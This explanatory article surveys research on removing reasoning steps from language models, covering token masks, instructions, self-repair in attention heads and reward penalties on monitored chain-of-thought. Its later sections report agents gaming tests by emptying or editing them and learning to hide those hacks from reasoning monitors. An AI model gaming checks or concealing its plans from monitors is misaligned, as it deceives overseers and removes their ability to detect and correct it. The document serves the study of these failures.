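Models also write invalid steps without any interference. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* using iGSM, a program that generates grade-school mathematics problems and records which quantities each answer depends on. Another program can therefore check every step of a solution.

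In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (an ileum is part of the gut), the number of manatees in each salt marsh is three more than the number of ilea in each manatee, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh contains. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, like hours on a clock, to keep the numbers small. The marsh has 18 + 3 = 21 manatees, so each manatee has 21 glands and 21 + 18 = 39 organs in total, which wraps around to 16. The marsh therefore has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which wraps around to 14.

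A model could reach 14 through invalid reasoning. When adding up a manatee's organs, it might use the number of manatees instead of the number of glands. Both are 21, so every number in the solution is right even though the step is wrong. An error can also have no effect on the result if the model later multiplies the wrong value by zero.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations and then gave them longer problems, with 4,096 at each length.

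| Operations in the problem | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid step | Invalid solutions whose errors show only against the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 95.0% |
| 20 | 83.3% | 7.5% | 78.1% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 31.6% | 51.2% |

On the longest problems, almost a third of correct answers came with invalid reasoning. The last column gives the share of those invalid solutions that had correct grammar and arithmetic, where the checker found the fault only by comparing the steps with the original problem. In nearly all of these cases, a step used the wrong quantity, and training for twice as long did not help.

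The researchers then trained other models on damaged solutions. Models trained on solutions to different problems always wrote irrelevant solutions, yet they answered 82% of problems of familiar length correctly. A model trained to give only the answer got 88%, so the mismatched solutions didn't help. Surprisingly, shuffled solutions did. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled into an unreadable block, a model solved 75% of 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for the answer-only model. The scrambled text still contained the names and numbers, and the model evidently used them.

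Some steps seem to be habits from training, when the question always concerned the last quantity in a chain of calculations. When the researchers asked about an earlier quantity, the share of correct 20-operation solutions that contained unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. Nearly all the extra steps led towards the quantity the original question had asked for.

These results show that the steps a proof needs can differ from the steps that lead a model to its answer. A reader might pick out the line on which a solution seems to depend and be wrong about its role in producing the answer. A reader might also dismiss an invalid step that caused the answer. Puduppully and colleagues checked only whether steps were valid, and their models had only 124 million weights each.

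Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, measured the effect of individual steps in much larger models. They slightly changed the numbers in a step, made the model answer immediately, and recorded how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this with the earlier steps intact, to see whether the step was necessary, and then with the numbers in the earlier steps changed too, to see whether the step was sufficient without them. The step's score is the average size of the two effects.

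For example, suppose that changing a step lowers the model's confidence from 98% to 96% when the earlier steps are intact, but from 70% to 10% when they are not. The effects are 0.02 and 0.60, which average to a score of 0.31. The first effect is small because the earlier steps already contain the same information and the model can use either source, so the first test alone would miss the step's influence.

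On competition mathematics, about 35% of the steps written by Kimi-K2.6, a large open-weight model, scored 0.005 or less, as did nearly 60% of those written by the smaller Qwen3.6-35B. Deleting the lowest-scoring half of the steps left another large model's accuracy mostly unchanged, while deleting the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it. Zhao and colleagues also trained a model on solutions shortened by removing low-scoring steps. Its reasoning fell from an average of 732 tokens to 488, and it still got 88% of problems right. But their score relies on forced answers, so it may underrate plans for the reason Bogdan and colleagues give.

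### Backup components inside the network

A network can also contain backup components. Each transformer layer has attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. If researchers delete a head and the answer does not change, the head may be irrelevant, or other components may have compensated for its loss.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found such compensation in a language model with 7 billion weights as it completed factual statements. When they disabled the attention heads in one layer, heads in a later layer often contributed more to the answer. Other late components, which normally reduce the leading answer's score, also reduced it less. When the disabled layer was in the middle of the model, these two changes together restored about 70% of the score the answer would otherwise have lost.

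In a well-known example, the small model GPT-2 completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Three heads contribute most to its choice of "Mary" over "John". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that the logit for "Mary", the raw score that the model converts into a probability, is normally 2.57 higher than the logit for "John". Deleting the three heads changes this gap by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Deleting all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

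Testing components one at a time can miss both the main heads and the backups. If either of two heads is enough to produce an answer, deleting either one changes nothing, and both seem irrelevant. Gong and colleagues therefore delete the main heads first and measure how much more each remaining head matters afterwards:

growth = effect of deleting the head once the main heads are gone − effect of deleting it in the intact model.

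Given one of the eight backups and one other head, this score ranks the backup higher about 94% of the time. The best of the scores they tried that use only the intact model manages 67%. When they first deleted a different set of three heads that did similar damage, the score no longer found the backups, so a backup seems to belong to particular components. In eight other models, the method also found missing parts of circuits better than random choice did. (A circuit is a group of components that together produce a behaviour.)

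Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups lie dormant. They think most apparent repair comes from counterweights, components that were already opposing the deleted one. Suppose a main component adds 4 points to an answer and a counterweight, reacting to it, subtracts 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Deleting the main component removes its 4 points but also stops the counterweight's subtraction, so the total falls to zero, a drop of 2.5 instead of 4. The network appears to have repaired 1.5 points of damage, although no component has taken over the lost work.

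To test this, they gradually varied the strength of the main signal instead of deleting it. A dormant backup should stay inactive until the signal gets weak enough, then switch on. A counterweight should respond in proportion to the signal, along the straight line E = own + γλ, where E is the component's contribution to the answer, own is its contribution without the main signal, and λ is the signal's strength (1 in the intact model and 0 when deleted). For a counterweight, γ is negative. When four models with 7 to 9 billion weights judged whether statements were true, 68 of 81 components responded to the main signal in this way, and 52 of those were counterweights. In GPT-2's "Mary" circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the line, and all seven were counterweights.

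Both mechanisms can operate in the same network. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) studied the same kind of sentence in six models of 410 million to 12 billion weights. They deleted enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of support for the right name. The smallest model made up the whole loss, while the largest still lost about 0.38. Counterweights normally subtract about 1.1 logits in the smallest model and 0.2 in the largest. But the largest model does have backups. In a separate test, preventing them from responding increased the damage by about 0.30.

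This evidence suggests that self-repair becomes less effective as models grow, at least for choosing a name, but a model with 12 billion weights is small by current standards. The evidence also has little bearing on Soares's argument that stronger systems will find ways around a block, because self-repair happens automatically as the network processes a token, without any search for a new plan.

Reasoning models can also lose many attention heads before their answers get worse. Bogdan and colleagues deleted heads from their 14-billion-weight model, which has 1,920 heads and solved 64% of a set of mathematics problems before any were deleted. Deleting 128 made no significant difference. Deleting 512 reduced accuracy to 28% when they chose heads that focus on a few key sentences, and to 37% when they chose mostly other heads in the same layers. Deleting a few heads can therefore leave a general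 ability intact, but it might also fail to remove an unwanted one.

### Sentence, idea and circuit

To remove a single reasoning step, a developer has to decide where it begins and ends. Sentences are convenient units because software can find them, but *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) notes that sentence boundaries do not reliably match logical steps. A sentence can contain two steps or only part of one.

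Sometimes an influence on the answer is spread across many sentences of the reasoning, so a developer has no specific sentence to delete. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. They picked 40 solutions in which the model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. Then they copied longer and longer portions of each solution into a prompt without the hint and had the model finish. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the copied portion grew, instead of jumping at one point. The hint had slightly biased many small decisions, including whether to stop and reconsider.

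Ideas are closer to what developers usually want to remove, but their boundaries depend on how similar two sentences must be to count as the same idea. The coding agent might replace "skip the failing tests" with "mark these tests as expected failures". Under a strict rule, this would count as a new idea, and the old one would appear to be gone. A looser rule might also match "run the tests again and skip the ones that already pass", which is harmless.

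In a circuit, a component's importance depends on which other components are present. The attention heads that produce the agent's plan could each look unimportant when removed alone, even if the plan depends on them as a group. These heads may also have other functions, such as helping the agent understand its test settings.

The right unit to remove depends on the purpose. To make reasoning shorter, a developer can cut sentences that have little effect on the answer, and it does not matter if the same information appears elsewhere. To stop the agent from skipping tests, the developer has to keep the idea of skipping them out of all later text, or disable the circuit and its backups.

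## Forbidding words or steps while the model runs

The most direct way to keep an idea out of a model's later text is to forbid it while the model runs. The developer does not edit the weights or activations, so the restriction can apply to one request and not the next.

Prompt suppression means instructing the model not to reason in a certain way, such as "do not consider skipping any tests". The instruction can cover an idea however it is worded, but the model may not follow it. Token masking changes how the software picks the next token so that tokens the developer has listed can never appear, but it blocks only those exact tokens.

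### How a mask works

If z(v) is the logit, or raw score, of a possible next token v, the model gives that token the probability

p(v) = e^z(v) / Σ e^z(u),

where the sum covers every token u that the model knows. To mask a token, the software sets its logit to minus infinity. Its term in the formula becomes zero, and the other tokens share the whole probability in the same proportions as before.

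Suppose, to keep the sums short, that a model knows only four words and has just finished a calculation.

| Next word (invented figures) | Logit z | e^z | Probability | Probability with "Wait" masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 2 | 7.39 | 53% | 0% |
| So | 1 | 2.72 | 20% | 42% |
| Thus | 1 | 2.72 | 20% | 42% |
| Rechecking | 0 | 1.00 | 7% | 16% |

The values of e^z add up to 13.83, and "Wait" accounts for 7.39 of that, or 53%. Masking "Wait" lowers the total to 6.44 and makes every other word 2.15 times as likely, including substitutes such as "Rechecking", which begins the same kind of step.

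A gentler version subtracts a fixed amount from a word's logit. Subtracting 2 from the logit of "Wait" would cut its probability from 53% to 13%, so the model could still use the word when its original probability was high.

Many words take up several tokens. To forbid such a word, Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng (2026), in *Revisiting Anthropomorphic Reflection Markers in Large Language Model Reasoning*, block only its last token, and only when the earlier ones have just appeared. For example, if "Alternatively" consists of tokens 201, 305 and 412, the mask blocks 412 whenever the text ends in 201, 305. By then the model has already written part of the word and has to finish it some other way.

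A developer could mask the word "skip" for the coding agent, but the agent could still write that it will leave the failing tests out. The mask would also block sentences that reject the idea, such as "I should not skip these tests". If the mask covered the agent's code as well as its reasoning, the agent could not use the skip function even where a programmer had asked for it.

### Reasoning without "wait"

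Most experiments with masks have targeted wasted effort instead of misconduct. Reasoning models often write "wait", "hmm" or "alternatively" before they check a result or try another approach, and they may do so long after they have found the right answer.

*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* (2025) describes a mask that stops a model from producing words like "wait" as it reasons. To choose which words to block, the researchers ran QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, 32 times on a high-school mathematics competition and took the 15 most frequent words. According to a summary by Yu and colleagues, the mask shortened the reasoning, and accuracy stayed the same or improved.

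*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) reports a similar result for the gentler method, a penalty on the logits of eight expressions, including "but" and "maybe". A 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote about 1,000 fewer tokens per response, on easy and hard problems alike, and its accuracy barely fell. Part of the reduction probably comes from preventing these expressions from triggering more of the same. When the researchers inserted a single "wait", the probability of another rose about 100-fold across the next 20 positions.

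Neither result shows whether the model stopped checking its work or only stopped announcing it. Yu and colleagues examined both accuracy and checking in two models that DeepSeek derived from its R1, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion weights. Their list of about 30 forbidden words includes "wait" and "hmm", but also everyday words such as "I", "we", "let" and "try". In one condition they told the model to use formal, objective language and avoid the listed words, and in the other they masked those words.

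The four benchmarks were BIG-Bench Hard, a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks; MMLU-Pro, multiple-choice questions on academic subjects; AIME 2024, 30 competition problems; and GSM8K, grade-school word problems. The figures below are the percentages of correct first attempts, averaged over five runs.

| Model and benchmark | No suppression | Instruction | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 | 33.1 | 28.5 |
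| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 | 9.4 | 8.9 |
| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 | 6.7 | 10.1 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 | 78.2 | 75.6 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 | 61.6 | 66.0 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 | 32.7 | 41.5 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 | 23.3 | 23.4 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 | 87.7 | 89.5 |

Suppression raised first-attempt accuracy in eight of the sixteen comparisons and lowered it in the other eight. The larger model did better with the mask than with the instruction on every benchmark. On AIME, one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, so small differences there mean little.

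The results look better on pass@16, which counts a problem as solved if any of sixteen attempts is correct. Suppression helped in thirteen of the sixteen comparisons on this measure. For example, the mask raised the larger model's AIME score from 48.1% to 58.8%. More varied attempts can raise pass@16 without raising first-attempt accuracy. Suppose one model always solves the same half of the problems, while another solves every problem half the time. Both score 50% on the first attempt, but with sixteen attempts the first model still scores 50% and the second scores nearly 100%. This variety is useful only if something can recognize the correct answer, as unit tests can for a program, so it doesn't help someone who asks a question only once.

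The experiment also limited each response to 4,096 tokens, which may explain much of the benefit. Without suppression, the smaller model scored 7.7% on MMLU-Pro, worse than random guessing among ten options, so many of its responses probably hit the limit before reaching an answer. Anything that shortened the reasoning would then raise accuracy by letting more responses finish, even if the removed steps had been useful.

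To test whether the choice of words mattered, Yu and colleagues also masked random words and words as common as the listed ones. On BIG-Bench Hard, masking the listed words raised the larger model's accuracy by 2.3 points, masking equally common words raised it by 1.2, and masking random words lowered it by 2.2. The listed words seem to have an effect of their own, but about half of the gain in this case came from masking common words of any kind.

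Even words that seem to carry little meaning can change a model's reasoning, because each word it writes affects the next. *Do Language Models Know Which Words Steer Their Reasoning?* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where a model's most likely next word was "complete", with a probability of 14.4%. Deleting an earlier "and" from the text lowered that probability to 8.5% and made "significant" the most likely word. A developer who masks a word for its meaning therefore also makes many small changes unrelated to that meaning.

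### Whether the checking continued

Yu and colleagues used another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to classify whether each response included a check of its reasoning. With the mask, the larger model usually still checked its reasoning, using different words. On GSM8K, almost all the responses that had included a check without the mask still included one with it. In one problem about apple trees, a model under the mask wrote that it must have misunderstood, reread the problem and changed its answer from 170 to 350 without using a forbidden word.

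Masking a word removes it but leaves the checking step in place. The instruction had nearly the opposite effect. On GSM8K, it eliminated checking from many of the larger model's responses. On MMLU-Pro, telling a model to avoid "wait" could make the word more frequent, perhaps because the instruction itself had put the word into the model's input.

Accuracy sometimes fell where checking did disappear. The larger model's GSM8K score fell by 3.5 points with the instruction and by 1.7 with the mask. On AIME, the instruction made the smaller model check less often, and its accuracy fell from 15.1% to 6.7%. This fits the earlier finding by von Recum and colleagues that phrases of doubt help models recover from errors. But the instruction also imposed a formal style and banned common words such as "I", so the loss of checking may not be the only cause of the lower accuracy.

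Both models are small, and Yu and colleagues found that the larger one kept checking its work more reliably. If that trend continues, masking words will be even less effective at removing a step from the much larger models now in use. Soares would predict this, though rephrasing "wait" is a far simpler workaround than the one in his story.

### Skipping written reasoning altogether

A developer can also remove all the written reasoning at once. Reasoning models normally write it in a separate section that ends with a special marker. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) explains how to skip it. Before the model starts, the software supplies the section, either empty or with a stock sentence saying that the thinking is finished. The model then goes straight to its answer. Many models save tokens this way and still do well on simpler tasks.

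*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that, with enough attempts per problem, the models tested did as well or better without written reasoning and used far fewer tokens. When both versions had about the same token budget, skipping the reasoning gave better results for most numbers of attempts.

Short attempts have an advantage when the total number of tokens is fixed. Suppose 8,000 tokens allow either one long attempt with a 60% chance of success or eight short ones with a 30% chance each. If the short attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%. The user still needs a way to pick out the correct one. If a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the chance per attempt is close to zero and more attempts hardly help.

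*AdaptThink* (2025) reports that written reasoning helps notably only on hard problems, and that skipping it on simple ones can improve accuracy as well as efficiency. This fits the idea that models need written reasoning mainly for long chains of dependent steps. Removing steps therefore saves computation when the problem is easy or the steps repeat what the text already contains, like the low-scoring steps that Zhao and colleagues deleted. It lowers accuracy when later steps depend on the missing ones, or when a missing step would have caught a mistake.

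A model given an empty reasoning section may still reason in words. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), the model may answer directly, start reasoning again and close the new stretch with a second marker, or reason inside its answer without any marker. *When to Continue Thinking* (2025) treats this renewed reasoning as useful and presents a training method that encourages it on hard problems and direct answers on easy ones. But if a developer skipped the reasoning section to get rid of a plan, the plan could reappear in the answer.

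The steps may also take place inside the network. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra can do far more without written reasoning than earlier models could. This includes tasks that require an immediate number, where the model cannot move its steps into the answer or a tool call. The UK AI Security Institute's tests suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. For a model like this, skipping the reasoning section reduces capability less than it did for earlier models, and is also weaker evidence that any particular reasoning has stopped.

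### Telling a model to leave values out

Some kinds of reasoning have no characteristic words to mask. An argument for honesty can mention trust, reputation or the risk of getting caught without using the word "honest". A developer who wants to exclude such arguments has to describe them in an instruction.

*From Behavior to Mechanism* (Jalal-Kamali, 2026) tested how six models respond to that kind of instruction. Each of 100 test items had two versions. In the first version of one item, the user has missed an important deadline, seriously harming the team, and asks what to do. The second version adds a request for a strictly pragmatic answer about damage control and self-protection, without ethics or honesty. The six models then sorted each response into a category without being told which model had written it. The final category was the most common label among the five other models.

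An answer counts as putting values in strategic language if it justifies them by self-interest, for example by recommending honesty because it protects the user's reputation. The table shows how many answers fell into each category when the prompt included the instruction.

| Model | Left values out | Put values in strategic language | Added a brief note on values | Complied but objected | Refused the framing |
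|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 65 | 10 | 0 | 17 | 8 |
| GPT-5 | 77 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 96 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82 | 13 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, most answers left values out, and 2% to 13% expressed them in strategic language. Without it, 1% to 14% of answers contained no values, and 17% to 68% expressed them in strategic language. The instruction therefore made values less common even in this disguised form. Open resistance to it came almost entirely from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.

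The exact rates are less certain than they look. The judges agreed well on whether a model had resisted the instruction, scoring 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They agreed much less, at 0.41, on whether a compliant answer had left values out, disguised them or added a brief note. For example, one judge could read advice to apologize to the team as pragmatic, while another could read it as a disguised appeal to decency.

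The answers also do not show how the model reasoned before giving them. Only DeepSeek-R1 supplied its reasoning along with its answers. In 83 of its 100 responses to the instruction, it acknowledged the ethical concern in its reasoning and then set it aside as outside the task. In the other 17, the concern never came up. The model did not object to leaving it out in any of the 100 responses. The concern was almost entirely missing from the answers, so judging by them alone would overstate how much the instruction removed it from the reasoning.

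The figure of 83 includes cases where R1 mentioned ethics only to note that the user did not want it. A model can hardly plan in writing to follow an instruction without naming what the instruction forbids. The result therefore doesn't show that R1 went through a full ethical argument 83 times and then hid it. Similarly, the coding agent's mention of skipping tests would be harmless if it wrote "I have been told not to skip tests" and then built the missing component.

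### Whether models can control their written reasoning

An instruction about reasoning can work only if the model can control what it writes while reasoning. CoT-Control, a benchmark that OpenAI used to test Astra, measures this ability. It has more than 13,000 tasks, each combining a question from an existing benchmark with a rule for the written reasoning. The rule might be to avoid certain words relevant to the problem, use only lowercase letters, or add a given word to every sentence.

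OpenAI compared how often three of its models followed rules about the form of their reasoning, using academic questions and reasoning between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the rule in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The rate increased in all three sets of questions and for all eight types of rule. Until recently, a developer could expect a model to break such a rule almost every time.

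The comparison holds length constant because longer reasoning is harder to control. Each new token is another chance to break a rule. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking the rule at each token, it would get through 1,000 tokens without breaking it 37% of the time, but 4,000 tokens only 2% of the time. Harder problems usually need longer reasoning, so compliance should be lowest on the problems where written reasoning matters most.

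In one published example, models had to work out the speed particles would need to reach a detector while alternating between capital and lowercase letters in their reasoning. GPT-5.5 spent much of its reasoning on whether and how to follow the rule, then reasoned normally. Sol reduced its reasoning to little more than a line of symbols. Astra followed the rule from the first word and worked through the physics. All three chose the correct answer, so following the rule did not prevent Astra from solving the problem, but one multiple-choice question is not enough to establish how such rules affect performance in general.

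There is some evidence of lower performance in another model, Gemini 4 Argon. According to the blog thezvi's summary of Google's safety report, Argon does worse on hard tasks when it alters its reasoning to avoid a monitor. Avoiding a monitor is more demanding than switching between capital and small letters, so an ordinary instruction could lower performance much less.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has so much more control. Its control rose during reinforcement learning, which had not happened to this extent in earlier models. OpenAI is fairly confident that it did not significantly reward or penalize the written reasoning directly, and does not think the model's architecture explains the difference. The increase accompanies Astra's greater ability to work without written reasoning. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues,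 2026) reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can both increase control. Models that are better at predicting text before this later training can also do more without writing their steps down.

When a model has more control over its written reasoning, a prompt is more likely to succeed in keeping forbidden words or steps out of the text, but OpenAI considers this control undesirable. If a model can write its reasoning in whatever form someone requests, the absence of a plan from that reasoning is weaker evidence that the model has no plan.

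## Penalising unwanted reasoning during training

Masks and instructions don't change a model's weights. To make a restriction last, a developer can build it into reinforcement learning by lowering the model's reward whenever the target step appears in its written reasoning. The model should then learn to stop writing the step.

Training produces too many attempts for people to read, so developers use a monitor to detect the unwanted step. The monitor is usually a language model with a short prompt describing what to look for. Unlike a mask, it can detect an idea in almost any wording.

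### How the penalty works

The simplest version subtracts a fixed amount from the task score:

R = T − λM.

R is the reward for one attempt. T is the task score, which for the coding agent is 1 if all tests pass and 0 if any fail. M is 1 if the monitor flags the reasoning and 0 otherwise, and λ is the penalty size, which the developer chooses.

Suppose λ is 1, the agent makes five attempts at the same half-finished program, and a crude monitor flags any mention of skipping tests. Many forms of reinforcement learning compare each attempt's score with the group average, then make attempts above the average more likely and those below it less likely.

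| Attempt (invented example) | T | M | Reward minus average, no penalty | Reward minus average, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plans in writing to skip the tests and skips them | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
| Skips the tests without mentioning it | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Builds the missing component | 1 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Considers skipping, rejects it and builds the component | 1 | 1 | +0.2 | −0.4 |
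| Tries to build the component and fails | 0 | 0 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

The average reward is 0.8 without the penalty and 0.4 with it. The update applies to every token in an attempt, so both the stated plan to skip and the skipping that follows it become rarer, as the developer wanted. But silent skipping gains exactly as much as honest work, because the formula treats them the same. A larger λ would increase the penalty on the open plan but still leave silent skipping with its full reward.

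The agent that considered skipping and rejected it also loses. A better monitor would spare it by flagging only a decision to skip.

Training can reinforce only behaviour that the agent tries. If the agent never skips work without saying so, training with the penalty can't reinforce this silent skipping. How quickly honest work and silent skipping become more common depends partly on how often each occurs at the start and how easy each is to learn.

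### OpenAI's experiment

OpenAI researchers published the first demonstration of this problem in March 2025, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues began by showing how much a monitor can detect from reasoning that nobody has penalized. They used GPT-4o, an older and weaker model, to monitor a frontier model as it trained on coding tasks. The frontier model discovered two tricks that worked on nearly every task: exiting the program before all the tests had run, and raising an exception that made the testing software skip them.

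GPT-4o caught 60% of these hacks when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it could also read the reasoning. The difference was largest for the early exit, where the rates were 40% and 93%. The monitor also found hacks that worked on only a few tasks, such as recovering the reference solution from compiled files left behind by mistake. The team used the monitor's reports to fix the flaws in the tasks, and the two common hacks quickly declined.

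The researchers then tested the penalty on a less advanced model. They needed a reliable count of cheating that did not depend on the monitor, so they made one kind of cheating easy to detect. The agent could edit the tests, although this was against its instructions. After each attempt, a program restored the original tests and ran them again. If all the tests had passed before and any now failed, the attempt counted as cheating. This check misses other methods, such as writing the expected answers into the code, but inspection suggested that editing the tests was the easiest trick for the agent to learn.

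Without a penalty, the agent cheated more and more as training went on, and said so in its reasoning. Halfway through training, the monitor, which read only the reasoning in this experiment, caught almost every case.

Baker and colleagues rewarded the penalized agent only if the tests passed and the monitor raised no alarm, so R = T × (1 − M). With λ set to 1, this differs from the earlier subtraction formula only for attempts that both fail the tests and trigger the monitor, which earn 0 instead of −1.

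The penalised agent solved more tasks honestly than the unpenalised agent and cheated less overall. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the penalty had hidden almost all of this cheating from the monitor.

In an example that OpenAI published, a test expects a counter to start at zero. The penalized agent's reasoning reads like ordinary debugging. The agent looks for the function that raises the counter and concludes that one does so by mistake. The only hint of what it does next is in the last few words of its reasoning, which give an alternative to fixing that function, "or test adapted to behavior". The agent then replaces the check in the test with a statement that does nothing.

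The penalty helped early in training, when the penalized agent produced more honest solutions than the other agent and cheated no more. But in a test where both agents could submit only solutions that the monitor accepted, the penalized agent's cheating began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training. A developer with a separate count of cheating could stop before that point. Most real tasks have no such count, and the monitor's alarms fade whether the agent has become honest or has learned to cheat without revealing it.

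That test also shows the effect of using the monitor only as a filter. The agent writes a solution, the monitor reads the reasoning, and the agent starts again if the monitor flags it, up to a limit of 32 tries. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 unfiltered attempts include 70 open hacks, 2 silent hacks, 8 honest solutions and 20 honest failures. A perfect filter for open hacks leaves 30 attempts, of which 2, or 7%, are silent hacks. The filter leaves the ratio of silent hacks to honest attempts unchanged, whereas training can raise it because each update changes what the agent tries next.

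The results fit this account. With the filter, the agent trained without a penalty submitted hacks at a steady, low rate. Midway through training, however, it often failed to produce an acceptable solution in 32 tries because it kept planning openly to cheat. The filter therefore used a lot of computing power and left some tasks undone, but the reasoning stayed readable.

More complicated misbehaviour would probably be harder to conceal than this experiment suggests. Emptying a test takes no planning, so the agent has little need to write anything down first. A monitor that could also see the agent's edits would have caught many of these simple hacks. Baker and colleagues expect complicated hacks to become easier to conceal too, as models learn to do more without written reasoning.

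The penalized agent improved at the coding tasks it trained on, but this does not show whether it lost capability on unrelated work.

OpenAI recommended that developers apply no strong pressure to the written reasoning of frontier models and treat even light pressure with extreme caution. Baker and colleagues accept that a company may then have to sell a slightly less capable model, or one that costs more to run, to keep its reasoning useful to a monitor. They call this a monitorability tax.

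### Hidden hacks in open models

Only OpenAI could inspect the models in its experiment. *When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reproduces the effect in models whose weights anyone can download. The models' reward combined the task score with the monitor's verdict, and they learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still hacking.

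The experiment used basic programming problems, which the model could solve honestly, and a setting called Largest Island, which rewarded only hacking. In Largest Island, the model could either hide its hacks or give up the reward, so some concealment is unsurprising. The programming problems are more worrying because the model could have earned the same reward there through honest work.

Because the weights were open, the researchers could also train linear probes on the activations at each position in the reasoning. The probes still caught a high share of the hacks after the monitor had stopped catching them. Information about the hack therefore remained in the internal computation after the penalty had removed it from the text.

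This is better evidence than most probe results, because the probe could not just be detecting an explicit admission in the model's text. But without an intervention on those activations, it does not show that the information caused the hack. The share of hacks caught must also be weighed against false alarms, since a probe that flagged every attempt would catch every hack.

When a model hacked, its activations during the reasoning also became less closely related to its activations during the answer. This suggests that what the model wrote in its reasoning had become partly disconnected from what it did.

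### How much went unspoken at Google

Concealment can also be far from total. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyses a small existing training run that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. The run was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main results.

During training, hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks with no mention in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

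Google gives the first two changes in relative terms, so they do not show how common hacking was. If, for example, a stretch of training at the start contained 100 hacks, and the number of hacks grew in proportion to the features associated with them, an equal stretch at the end would contain 126.

| Hacks, for every 100 at the start | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 88.8 | 80.1 |
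| Not mentioned | 11.2 | 45.9 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

On this assumption, hacks not mentioned in the reasoning became about four times as common. A perfect monitor of the reasoning would have shown a 10% fall in hacking while the true number rose by 26%. A developer who only counted suspicious words might have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half.

Oddly, the words fell by 61% while the hacks mentioned fell by only about 10%. The model may have described each hack in fewer or milder words. It may also have stopped mentioning hacks in attempts where it did not hack, including cases where it used to consider a shortcut and reject it. If so, the penalty also removed some reasoning that a developer would want to keep.

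The assumption behind the table could be wrong, because an honest solution can share features with a hack. If the total number of hacks had stayed at 100, unspoken hacks would still have risen, but to 36.4 instead of 45.9. Total hacking would have had to fall by more than two-thirds to keep unspoken hacks from rising, and the features in the solutions suggest that it increased.

Google also had a comparable run in which the grading process no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the drop in mentions. It is not evidence that the pressure caused the extra hacking, since hacking often increases during training on flawed tasks, as it did for the agent that OpenAI trained without a penalty.

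At the end of Google's run, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks, whereas by the end of OpenAI's experiment the monitor was missing nearly all of them. The figures are not strictly comparable, since the first measures whether the model mentioned a hack and the second whether a particular monitor caught it, but they suggest that the degree of concealment can vary.

### Grading reasoning by accident

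Developers can reward or penalise a model's reasoning without intending to. A large company trains its models on many kinds of task, each with its own grading code. If that code receives the model's reasoning along with the rest of its attempt, the reasoning may affect the score.

Anthropic disclosed such a case in its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. A technical error gave the grading code access to the model's reasoning in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a task). The affected tasks involved operating a computer through its screen, office work, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

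A grader that has access to the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalize it. For example, a program that only runs unit tests gives the same score whatever the reasoning contains. But in some cases the graders with access included preference models, which are trained to score responses by how much people would like them. A preference model might well give a lower score to an attempt whose reasoning contained an unpleasant plan, which would have the same effect as a deliberate penalty.

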